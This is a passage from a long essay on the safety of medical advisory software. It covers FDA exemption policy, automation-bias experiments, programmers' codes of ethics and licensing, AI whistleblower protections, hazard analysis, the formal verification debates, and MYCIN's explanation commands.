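One of the FDA's new examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. This is close to what MYCIN did, but the example does not mention allergies. The FDA does recommend that programs include all material information and show the doctor what patient information is missing, so a careful developer would add a question about allergies or at least a warning. But a developer that believes its program qualifies for the exemption does not have to submit it for review, so the FDA may not learn of the omission until after a patient goes into shock.

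The exemption does not cover software for urgent decisions. A program that predicts heart trouble at some point in the future may be exempt, but the FDA regulates the same program if it predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. William Brown made the same point on the RISKS Forum in 1987.

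Programs that advise patients directly are also still devices, as Mortimer's home program probably was in 1989. Under other policies, however, the FDA does not regulate many low-risk ones, and Covington found nothing new in the guidance about health chatbots or symptom checkers. The FDA mentions AI only in passing, as one method that a developer might describe to users, so it is unclear whether a language model can meet the fourth condition. Its developer can describe the training data and publish test results, but a doctor would learn from those how the model has performed in general, not why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

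The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among the functions that can be exempt. In a 2017 case about prescription software, however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, excessive doses or reasons not to give a drug. Australia is closer to the American position. Since 2021 it has exempted some programs that support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* observes that the clinician's independent role helps to shield developers from regulatory scrutiny.

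### How well people check computers

In 1983, four years before the FDA's first draft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a human check might fail. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* dealt with operators who monitored automatic controls in factories and power plants. She argued that even a motivated person cannot stay alert for rare faults for much longer than half an hour. Skills also fade when the machine does the work, although the operator needs them most when the machine fails. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject.

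The third problem is the most serious for expert systems. Their developers promoted them as a way to bring specialists' knowledge to doctors who lacked it, and the FDA exempted them because those same doctors could check the advice.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people behave with an unreliable aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, tracking a target while watching gauges. Half had a computer that alerted them to problems and recommended what to do. The students knew that the computer could make mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate. When the computer failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended the wrong action, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time,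 even though the gauges contradicted it.

Psychologists call this automation bias. It includes errors of omission, when people miss something because the computer did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow its bad advice. The allergy case involves both, since the program did not flag the allergy and then recommended penicillin.

The students were not pilots, and little depended on their mistakes. In follow-up experiments published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That gives some support to the exemption, because doctors answer for their decisions. But warning people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and two people working together did no better than one.

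In its 2026 guidance, the FDA accepts that automation bias exists and gets worse under time pressure. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticizes the agency for supporting this with a single aerospace article from 2004, before smartphones were common. That is weak support, but newer experiments with clinicians suggest the same.

The largest of these, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Among clinicians who also saw which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points below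 the 73% baseline.

A program that reads X-rays would be a regulated device in the United States, so the trial does not test the exemption directly, but it casts doubt on the idea that showing the basis for a program's advice lets a professional spot its mistakes. The explanations were pictures, though, and a doctor may find a written rule or a quoted guideline easier to judge.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a smaller randomised trial of a program closer to the exempt kind. The researchers gave six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. If the errors lowered scores only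 on those three cases, the drop there was roughly 23 points.

Some recent evidence also supports Bainbridge's point about fading skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

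Doctors may still be a useful check, and they may do better with the programs than without them. By Jabbour's figures, taken at face value, clinicians gain overall as long as the biased advice appears in fewer than about one case in five, because 2.9 × 0.8 is about equal to 11.3 × 0.2. The net effect therefore depends on how often the program is wrong, which no regulator examines before an exempt program goes on sale. If a program gives 10,000 recommendations a year and 2% of them are dangerous, doctors who followed bad advice as often as Skitka's students would let 130 of the 200 through.

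The FDA acknowledges that some developers may need usability tests to check whether professionals can review their program's recommendations. A trial with planted errors, like the one in Pakistan, would test this directly, but the guidance is not binding and cannot require one.

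## How codes of ethics and licences were meant to bind programmers

The FDA could leave advisory programs to doctors partly because doctors answer to a licensing board. A doctor who keeps ignoring allergy warnings can lose the right to practise medicine, regardless of the outcome of any lawsuit. No board could bar the people who wrote the programs from working as programmers.

A profession usually controls who enters it by requiring a degree, supervised work and an exam. It adopts a code of conduct, hears complaints and can expel people who break the code. Expulsion matters because the state makes it illegal to practise without a licence. The table compares an engineer licensed in Texas with a programmer who belonged to the ACM, a society for computer scientists.

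| Step | Licensed engineer in Texas | Programmer in the ACM |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | State board checks education, experience and usually exams | Application and annual dues |
| Code | State rules with legal force | The society's own code |
| Complaint | To the state board | To the ACM |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of the licence | Loss of membership |
| Work afterwards | May not practise as an engineer | May go on programming |

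The Texas Board of Professional Engineers used its powers, though often for minor violations. Its *Board Issues Administrative Penalties* (1998) reports fines of up to $1,000 each for 22 engineers since the previous autumn. The fine for failing to send the board an imprint of one's official seal was $150. The more important rule, as the training company PDHonline summarises it, requires engineers to inform their employer and the proper authorities when someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers the public.

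Programmers had no such obligation in law. They also didn't have to join the ACM, so many were outside even its limited reach.

### What the codes required

The ACM adopted its first full code in 1972. The abridged version in *Codes of Ethics*, a textbook appendix, told members to "consider" public health, privacy and welfare in their work but included no duty to report a danger. An early code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), in the same appendix, went further and told members to protect public safety and speak out against abuses.

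The ACM wrote a new code in 1992. Then a joint task force of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, chaired by the ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, wrote one specifically for software engineers. Both societies approved it in late 1998, and the ACM's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, printed the full text in "Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved".

| Code | Public safety | Reporting danger | Penalty |
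|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, 1972 | Consider public health and welfare | No specific duty in the abridged text | Disciplinary rules for members |
| ACM, 1992 | Avoid harm and follow accepted standards of design and testing | Report signs of serious danger, and perhaps "blow the whistle" if superiors do nothing | Possible loss of membership for gross misconduct |
| Joint code, 1998 | Approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe | Disclose any actual or potential danger to the appropriate people or authorities | None specified |

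The differences would have mattered at AECL, the maker of the Therac-25. After the Hamilton overdose, its engineers suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. An engineer who considered patients' safety but kept quiet would arguably have satisfied the 1972 wording, whereas the 1992 code would have required the engineer to report the danger. But ACM (1992) also warned that "capricious or misguided" reports can do harm and called for a thorough assessment first, which would have given a cautious engineer a reason to wait.

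The joint code removed most of that excuse. Gotterbarn recalled that reviewers added the words "actual or potential" so that nobody could justify silence by saying a danger was not yet real. They also deleted "significant" from a clause on reporting errors, because a programmer who had found many errors might claim that none seemed significant. Under the code, AECL's engineers would have had to tell other hospitals about the Hamilton accident before they knew its cause.

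When Tim Still, the physicist at Marietta, told colleagues about the first injury, AECL warned him about libel. He had done roughly what the joint code later called for. Under the code, managers must not punish anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project, but this could not have protected a customer like Still from a manufacturer's lawyers.

### Who was punished

The ACM meant its 1972 code to work much like a licensing board's. According to Kremer's summary in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, professional societies had traditionally listed violations, threatened sanctions and set up review boards, partly to persuade the public that they could regulate themselves. The ACM followed this model but found it hard to review members' conduct. In 1992 it put more weight on educating members, and its new code described adherence as "largely a voluntary matter".

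Gotterbarn said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but "It didn't happen a lot." A committee that the ACM set up to decide how much to disclose about such cases later reported in *Communications of the ACM* that there had been 5 to 10 complaints a year under the ethics code since 2018. Of these, 2 to 5 a year were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. There were also about 100 complaints a year about publications, such as plagiarism, of which about 35 were actionable.

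The best-documented expulsion also concerned publishing. In June 2021 the ACM's Council voted unanimously to revoke the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, he had shared reviewers' names and scores with a student whose paper was under review, and arranged for reviewers to post comments the student had drafted. He may not publish with the ACM until 2036. The ACM and the IEEE had received the first complaints in June 2019, according to ACM SIGARCH's *JIC Public Announcement* (2021), so the case took two years despite dozens of incriminating messages.

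The ACM has not publicised an expulsion over software that injured someone. It keeps most proceedings confidential, so there may have been one, but its procedures make that unlikely. A 2022 version of the procedures normally requires a complaint to be filed within 180 days of the violation. When the full Council hears a case, three-quarters of all Council members must vote for any penalty. The ACM can also decline a complaint if the matter is already the subject of a lawsuit or a government investigation.

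Under those rules, a complaint about the Therac-25's programmer would probably have failed before anyone examined the code. The first known overdose came more than two years after the machine went on sale, so one about careless programming would have missed the deadline unless the chair made an exception. By the time the software was under suspicion, there were also lawsuits and an FDA investigation. The programmer would also have had to be a member. The rules are sensible for a society that cannot compel witnesses or pay for a long inquiry, but they suit misconduct at a conference much better than a fault in a machine that goes undetected for years.

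### A licence in Texas

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a distinct branch of engineering and began licensing people in it. It did so partly because many people working at companies called themselves software engineers without a licence, although *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* defines an "engineer" as a person licensed to practise engineering in the state.

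The subject had no exam yet, so the board relied on applicants' experience. According to Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)*, an applicant needed nine references and 16 years of engineering work. A bachelor's degree from an accredited programme reduced the 16 years to 12, and a suitable PhD reduced them to 6.

David Parnas, a computer scientist working in Canada, was among the best-known supporters of licensing. He held that people who write software for products such as aircraft and medical machines are doing engineering, so they should have an engineer's education and legal obligations. Canada's accreditation board approved its first three software engineering degrees in 2001. In South Africa, Alheit had also recommended professional status for the software industry to make programs safer.

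A more guarded supporter wrote in Communications of the ACM that licensing would force the field to define what its members ought to know, and could keep unqualified people away from software that affects public safety. The Texas rule about overruled engineers provides a further argument. If the law had required a licensed engineer to approve the Therac-25's design, that engineer could have refused to approve a machine without hardware interlocks, and AECL could not have given the job to someone with no licence to lose.

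In May 1999 the ACM's Council declared that licensing software engineers was premature and "would not be effective" against problems of quality and reliability. The ACM kept working with the IEEE Computer Society to define the field's core knowledge until June 2000, when it pulled out. John White and Barbara Simons explained in Communications of the ACM that the Council had become concerned the joint effort was turning mainly into a service to the Texas board.

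Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, was on the sceptical side. She and John Knight chaired the ACM task force behind Communications of the ACM's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, which asked whether people working on safety-critical systems should be licensed as professional engineers. The ACM's case against it had three main parts:

- Candidates would have to pass exams in subjects that most software engineers never study and do not need.
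- A licence would do little or nothing to make software safer.
- The proposed body of core knowledge left out most of what safety-critical work requires, such as the special methods for real-time software.

Ken Kennedy and Moshe Vardi of Rice University wrote in Communications of the ACM that companies, not individual engineers, develop most software. Civil engineers often sell their services directly to clients, who therefore benefit from knowing that the engineer is competent, but a patient does not choose the programmer of a radiation machine.

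The ACM was right about the exams, and its last point was damaging because a licence that omitted real-time software would not have covered the Tyler bug. Kennedy and Vardi's argument is less convincing. An employee of a large company needs a licence's protection more than an independent engineer does, since the employee has a boss who can overrule them. But the law would first have had to require that licensed people do the work. Müller notes that the American electrical and telephone industries had won an exemption from engineering licences long before, and many states also exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products. With such an exemption, a manufacturer like AECL could have ignored the Texas licence.

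### An exam that few people took

Supporters kept working on a national licensing exam for software engineers. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes the tests that state boards use, approved one in 2009 and began offering it in April 2013, with the IEEE's American branch as co-sponsor. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which had campaigned for the exam, argued in its account of the project that software engineers build critical systems for emergency dispatch, information security and power grids.

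Few people took the NCEES software exam. NCEES counted 81 candidates in five annual sittings, or about 16 a year, and 19 people registered for April 2018. Its rules require a review when an exam attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings. NCEES held the last software exam in April 2019. Its undated figures list 16 first-time candidates for the software exam, compared with 1,608 for electrical power.

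IEEE-USA InSight blamed low demand for the software licensing exam on a preliminary exam in the fundamentals of engineering, for which many competent software engineers did not have the background. The ACM had pointed out the same difficulty. The larger problem was probably that almost no programming job required the licence, while power engineers often need one to sign plans. Low demand for a voluntary exam is weak evidence about whether a compulsory one would have prevented injuries.

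### An experiment with the ACM code

A code of ethics doesn't need penalties if people follow it without them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code influenced developers' choices, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, most of them over 40.

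All participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. A random half learned that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The other half learned that it rested on the ACM code, and they saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most of them adapted from real questions on a programmers' forum. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

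The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43%) said they would build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who had not. That difference could easily be due to chance.

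The study was too small to reliably detect modest effects. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had a good chance (80%) of detecting an effect on a single dilemma only if the code shifted answers by roughly 27 percentage points. It would probably have missed a code that persuaded one developer in ten to refuse, though such a code would be well worth having. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the result concerns only what the ACM's text adds to a general reminder. Participants said what they would do instead of acting, and McNamara and colleagues could check only whether the students had opened the full code. Several earlier experiments in other kinds of business found that a code reduced unethical choices, while others found no effect.

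In the same study, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them would have built the test-evading software. Of the 44 who did not mention it, 12 would have. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that students learn more from a vivid case than from a list of principles.

### What a code can do without penalties

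Gotterbarn (1999), in *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You*, wrote that the joint code had "no realistic sanctions" because software engineers did not have to belong to any one society. He thought a code for a young profession should mainly educate and guide people and support those who object.

In *Computer Ethics in the Undergraduate Curriculum*, Gotterbarn and Keith Miller used the joint code to work through three cases for computer science students. This is closer to the Volkswagen result than to the main experiment, in which participants read a code once, on their own, and then answered a questionnaire without discussing how a clause applied to a decision. No one knows whether such teaching changes what graduates do ten years later.

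In 1972 the Bay Area's new rail system, BART, fired three engineers who had warned that its automatic train control was unsafe. When they sued, the IEEE filed a brief arguing that engineers' duty to protect the public should count in their favour. The engineers settled, so no court ruled on the argument. A code can also help an employee before a dispute leads to a firing or a lawsuit. A programmer who refuses to release untested software can cite a published professional duty, which is harder to reject than a personal scruple.

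Employers could give the code more force than the societies could. Gotterbarn reported that some had put it into employment contracts, and that early adopters included Britain's Royal Mail and a Siemens software centre in Bangalore. An employee who broke the code could then lose their job. But the employer decides when to enforce the contract, and an employer that wants to ship a product early is unlikely to dismiss an engineer who breaks the code to help.

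The remaining use of a code is in court, as evidence of the standard of care. Gotterbarn expected penalties to follow once the public and legislators treated breaking the code as negligence or malpractice. The joint code contained some clauses a plaintiff could have used, including duties to document significant problems and to ensure adequate testing. Some reviewers had asked for exact requirements, such as a particular kind of test for every program above a set level of complexity, but the task force refused because such rules would soon be obsolete. The refusal was reasonable for a document that took more than a year to revise, but it left lawyers to argue over what "adequate" meant, much as they would have without a code.

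### Duties and protections for people who build AI

The ACM's present code dates from 2018 and covers machine learning directly. *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* reports that the code calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of such systems. If developers cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess the system frequently or not deploy it, according to Xconomy. This rule closely fits a chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people, but the developer still decides how often to reassess it. Where no suitable standard of care exists, developers have a duty to see that someone develops one. Gotterbarn described the ACM's approach to violations as "We'll talk to you about it."

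AI companies have also written their own principles. Google published a set in June 2018, after thousands of its employees objected to its work on military drones, and the set included a promise not to build AI weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025. A company can enforce its principles on its staff far more effectively than the ACM can enforce its code on members, but the company can also rewrite its principles when they become inconvenient.

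In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to create anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. The joint code had required software engineers to report dangers and forbidden managers to punish them for it, but it could not stop a company from suing or dismissing anyone. The employees also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal.

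California addressed part of this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of the leading developers who assess or manage the most serious safety risks, if they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who warned about a fault like the Therac-25's, which injured one patient at a time, would therefore need protection from another law.

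The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would apply across the United States and sets no minimum number of victims. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive was due to cover reports of breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. These measures protect people who choose to speak, but they do not require an AI developer's staff to tell the authorities when their employer overrules them on safety, as a licensed engineer in Texas must.

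## How engineers tried to build safety in

The 1998 code required software engineers to approve a program only if they had good reason to believe it was safe, but it did not specify how to establish that. Nancy Leveson thought many engineers were checking for reliability instead of safety, and she distinguished the two in her 1986 survey article *Software Safety: Why, What, and How*. A program is reliable to the extent that it does what its specification requires, and safe to the extent that it does not lead to harm, whether or not it does its job.

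### Reliable programs that hurt people

Suppose a hospital wants a program to recommend the daily dose of an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high doses. The specification calls for 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A nurse enters 154, the patient's weight in pounds, and the program recommends 770 mg. The patient weighs 70 kg and should get 350 mg. The program is perfectly reliable, because it meets its specification every time, but it has recommended more than twice the right dose.

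Suppose another dosing program crashes for one patient in three and displays nothing until someone restarts it. It is very unreliable, but if the ward pharmacist has a printed dosing chart, a crash causes a delay of a few minutes and harms nobody.

The crashing program is safe only because of the chart. At night, with no pharmacist and a patient who needs the drug at once, a blank screen could be dangerous too. Unlike a radiation machine, which is clearly safe when it is off, a program that gives advice often has no safe state, because people come to depend on the advice.

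### Working back from an overdose

An engineer doing the kind of hazard analysis Leveson recommended would first list the harms the dosing program could contribute to. There are at least three: too much of the drug, too little, or a drug the patient can't tolerate. The table covers only overdoses.

| What could cause it | How it happens | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the wrong unit | 154 pounds entered as kilograms gives 770 mg | Make the user choose a unit, and compare the entry with the last recorded weight |
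| Failing kidneys | A normal dose builds up in the body over several days | Require a recent kidney test before giving a recommendation |
| Repeated dose | Two doctors follow the same recommendation | Check what the patient has already received |
| Fault in the program | The calculation itself goes wrong | Have a separate check block any dose over 500 mg |

An analyst can then trace the overdose back through the code using a method called software fault tree analysis. The analyst starts by assuming that the program has recommended more than 500 mg. The last step multiplies the weight by 5, so the weight must have been above 100 kg. The step before that accepts any number from the keyboard, so the overdose is possible. If the programmer adds a step that asks a second person to confirm any weight above 100 kg, the overdose requires two people to make the same mistake.

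This is less work than proving the whole program correct, because the analyst follows only the paths that lead to harm. But the result depends on how the analyst defines harm. A patient who weighs 40 kg, or 88 pounds, should get 200 mg. The same mistake of treating pounds as kilograms would give 440 mg, which is more than double the right dose but still under the 500 mg limit. The limit also doesn't protect a patient with failing kidneys, who might be harmed by 350 mg.

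Engineers did use these methods, mostly on machines. In 1983, Leveson and Peter Harvey tried a software fault tree on the roughly thousand-line control program of a small research satellite and found a dangerous failure that testing had missed. Leveson's *Building Safe Software* (1986) described a set of safety tools called Murphy, some of which her group had developed and others it had only planned. Leveson and Turner describe a US Air Force requirement that contractors for space systems give users a report on each system's hazards and on accidents involving similar hardware. Hospitals with a Therac-25 had been unable to get this kind of accident information from AECL. Leveson and Turner thought the full programme impractical for commercial products but suggested that governments could require something similar.

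The most impressive safety record that Leveson cites comes from submarines. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the US Navy set up a programme that accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results, and not estimated probabilities of future accidents. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years. Over the next 54 years, it lost none that the programme had certified, compared with the roughly 18 losses expected at the old rate. The programme was not mainly about software, and submarines also improved in other ways, so the figures can't show how much a hazard analysis would help a dosing program.

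The idea remained largely a proposal for expert systems. *Liability and risk management for defective expert systems* (Hyman, 1988) recommended using system safety methods when developing, choosing and using medical programs. *Legal liability and system safety applied to expert systems* (Hyman, Johnston and Spar, 1989) urged designers of expert systems in general to do the same. A hazard analysis would probably have caught the missing allergy question in the antibiotic program, because it starts from possible harms, and giving a patient a drug they can't tolerate is an obvious one. It would have helped less with judgements like the extra weight MYCIN gave to *Pseudomonas*.

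### What a proof can show

A hazard analysis finds only dangers that someone thinks to look for. Some computer scientists wanted a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that a program was correct. In formal verification, the developer writes a specification in precise notation and then proves that the program meets it. For the dosing program, a proof could cover every weight, including those left out of a test on 1,000 weights.

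In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, compared testing a program to checking a theorem by trying a few numbers, and called the practice "a mathematical disgrace".

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, objected that such proofs did not establish correctness in the ordinary sense. Brian Cantwell Smith was a computer scientist at Xerox and a member of CPSR, and he presented the paper at a physicians' conference on accidental nuclear war. He gave the example of a program that splits a number *C* into two factors, with this specification:

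Given *C*, produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*.

Suppose a developer proves that a factoring program meets its specification, then enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification didn't rule out 1 as a factor. Even after the developer adds that condition, the program could return −1 and −14 and still satisfy the specification. Smith concluded that a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree, and he wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency".

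Smith was more worried about the gap between the descriptions and the world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not considered. Officers judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argued that proving the program met its specification would not have helped, because the specification would have left out the moon too.

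The dosing program has the same problem. A mathematician could prove that it always returns five times the number entered, and the proof would still hold if a nurse entered the weight in pounds. Smith still thought verification was useful, because writing an exact specification forces developers to state their assumptions and often exposes simple bugs. But he objected to the claim that a verified program would do what people intended.

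Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract procedure, from a program running on a physical machine. People can prove things about an algorithm by logic alone, but they can learn how a machine behaves only from experience. He therefore held that a complete guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

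Ten researchers, including Leveson and Peter Neumann of the RISKS Forum, responded furiously to Fetzer in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They accused him of attacking a straw man, saying that verification researchers did not promise an absolute guarantee about hardware. They pointed to existing work on compilers, operating systems and computer hardware, and said the aim was to build systems whose developers would take responsibility for the consequences. Fetzer replied that leading figures such as Tony Hoare had claimed certainty. He added that he did not think verification was useless, but that nobody should pursue it believing it could guarantee performance.

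Hoare had written that people could discover all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" from its text by pure deduction. The logician Jon Barwise left out the words "in any given environment" when he quoted this in his account of the dispute, and a reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out the omission. Dudley also noted that Hoare had elsewhere described programming as a mathematical activity but had added that "all the actual evidence" was against this.

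I find Barwise's (1989) answer to Fetzer, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the most convincing. He argued that all applied mathematics is about models, and that engineers have good reason to trust some of them. Models of computers are unusually reliable because people design computers to behave in a particular way. If Fetzer's argument counted against verifying programs, it would count equally against calculating the load on a bridge. Barwise agreed with Smith that the serious difficulty was modelling a system's users and surroundings, and wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison.

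Smith put the longest programs that people could verify at several hundred lines, but in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. They listed the proof's assumptions, including that the hardware works correctly. Verifying longer programs does not answer Smith's objection, because someone still has to decide what the specification should say.

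Engineers used both proof and hazard analysis on the emergency shutdown software at the Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario around 1990. Canada's nuclear regulator would not accept the software until engineers had checked it against mathematical tables of its required behaviour. Ontario Hydro, which owned the plant, also analysed the software using fault trees. The software suited these methods because it had one narrow job and shutting down the reactor was the safe thing to do.

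### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas, who later advised the Canadian regulator on Darlington and supported licences for software engineers, resigned on 28 June 1985 from a panel advising the US Defense Department on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned missile shield. He did not oppose weapons work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) gives his reasons in eight short essays.

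Some of the reasons apply to all software. An engineer who tests a bridge with 10 tonnes and then 11 can reasonably expect no surprise at 10.5, because small changes in the load have small effects. Engineers can't assume this of software. The Therac-25's counter bug at Yakima, for instance, had an effect only on every 256th pass. Parnas thought this difference was permanent and that it explained why even excellent programmers produced unreliable programs.

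The missile shield added problems of its own:

- The software had to recognise warheads and decoys whose behaviour the enemy could change on the day of the attack.
- An attack could knock out an unpredictable part of the computer network.
- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a war.
- The war would be over too quickly for people to correct faults, as programmers had done aboard Navy ships and in Vietnam.
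- The software had to meet strict deadlines although nobody could predict the heaviest workload.
- It would be larger than any earlier system, and engineers would keep changing its parts separately.

Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the software, though he did not claim that it would certainly fail. He expected neither AI nor mathematical proof to provide such grounds.

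McCarthy replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That may be true, but it does not answer Parnas's main point. A proof would have had to rely on assumptions about Soviet decoys, and the Soviet Union could have made those assumptions false.

Other panel members thought Parnas had judged an undeveloped concept too hastily, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. In December 1985, they concluded in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* that engineers could develop the necessary software within several years. But they agreed that there were "inflexible limits in the complexity and reliability that can be achieved". They proposed designing the weapons and software together and letting parts of the system fight with little central coordination. Engineers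 could then test a small part to estimate how the whole would perform.

The panel's design handled the problem of size well but was weaker against decoys, because every part might misjudge an unfamiliar decoy in the same way. Parnas also held the system to a stricter standard than the panel did, President Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, and thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. The United States never built the full shield, so no war or test settled the argument.

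### MYCIN's explanations

People using an expert system had time to ask it questions, a safeguard that was not possible with a missile shield. MYCIN's builders gave users two commands for this, WHY and HOW, which displayed the program's own rules.

The cold and aspirin rules from Mortimer's example show how this worked. When asked whether the patient has a temperature, the doctor types WHY. The program displays the symptom rule, the established fact that the patient has a running nose, and its current goal, which is to determine whether the patient has a cold. If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up the chain and displays the aspirin rule, which needs that result to produce a prescription. HOW moves down the chain. If the doctor asks how the program concluded that the patient has a cold, it displays the symptom rule, the household rule and the facts that satisfied them.

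The team built these commands and used them daily to find faulty rules. When Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe surveyed physicians about computer advice, the physicians considered a program's ability to explain its advice more important than never making a mistake. But the blinded test of MYCIN compared only prescriptions, so it did not show whether explanations helped doctors catch bad prescriptions.

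William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, explained in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that the rules left out much of what a learner needed. One rule told MYCIN not to give tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently. HOW could display the rule but not this reason, because nobody had put the reason into the program. A doctor treating a child with a deadly infection would need to know it, because treating the infection may matter more than avoiding stained teeth.

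Some knowledge was hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. Clancey's example was a rule about meningitis in alcoholics, which checked that the patient was an adult before checking for alcoholism. The specialists had put age first so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. In MYCIN's explanations, the age condition looked like another piece of medical evidence.

William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to supply the missing reasons for a program's advice. His program XPLAIN used stored medical facts to generate part of an adviser on digitalis, a heart drug, and kept a record of how it had used those facts. It could therefore explain that the adviser lowered the dose for patients with high calcium because both calcium and digitalis can disturb the heart's rhythm. XPLAIN was a research prototype, and someone had to write down the underlying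 medical knowledge first.

Neither approach could warn of a rule that nobody had written, such as the allergy check missing from the antibiotic program.

### Fox's separate safety rules

John Fox, who led a computing group at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, wanted expert systems to check their own recommendations for danger. He accepted that designers should analyse hazards in advance, but a medical expert system is used for patients its designers did not anticipate. In *On the Soundness and Safety of Expert Systems* (1993), and later with Subrata Das in the book *Safe and Sound* (2000), he proposed adding a separate set of safety rules that the program would apply to each case.

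A working example was ELEKTRA, a signalling system on the Austrian railways. One program worked out how to set the signals and points for a train. A separate rule-based program, known as a safety bag, acted as a software interlock. It checked each command against safety rules, and the equipment moved only if the command passed.

For medicine, Fox's colleagues looked for general rules in written plans for cancer treatment. Peter Hammond and others found that many of the precautions in these plans followed a few patterns, including:

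- Anticipate a treatment's harmful effects and prevent them. Doctors give extra fluids with the cancer drug cisplatin, for example, because it can damage the kidneys.
- Avoid adding a treatment that makes an existing hazard worse.
- Avoid adding a treatment that weakens the benefit of another.
- Watch for signs that a harmful effect is beginning.

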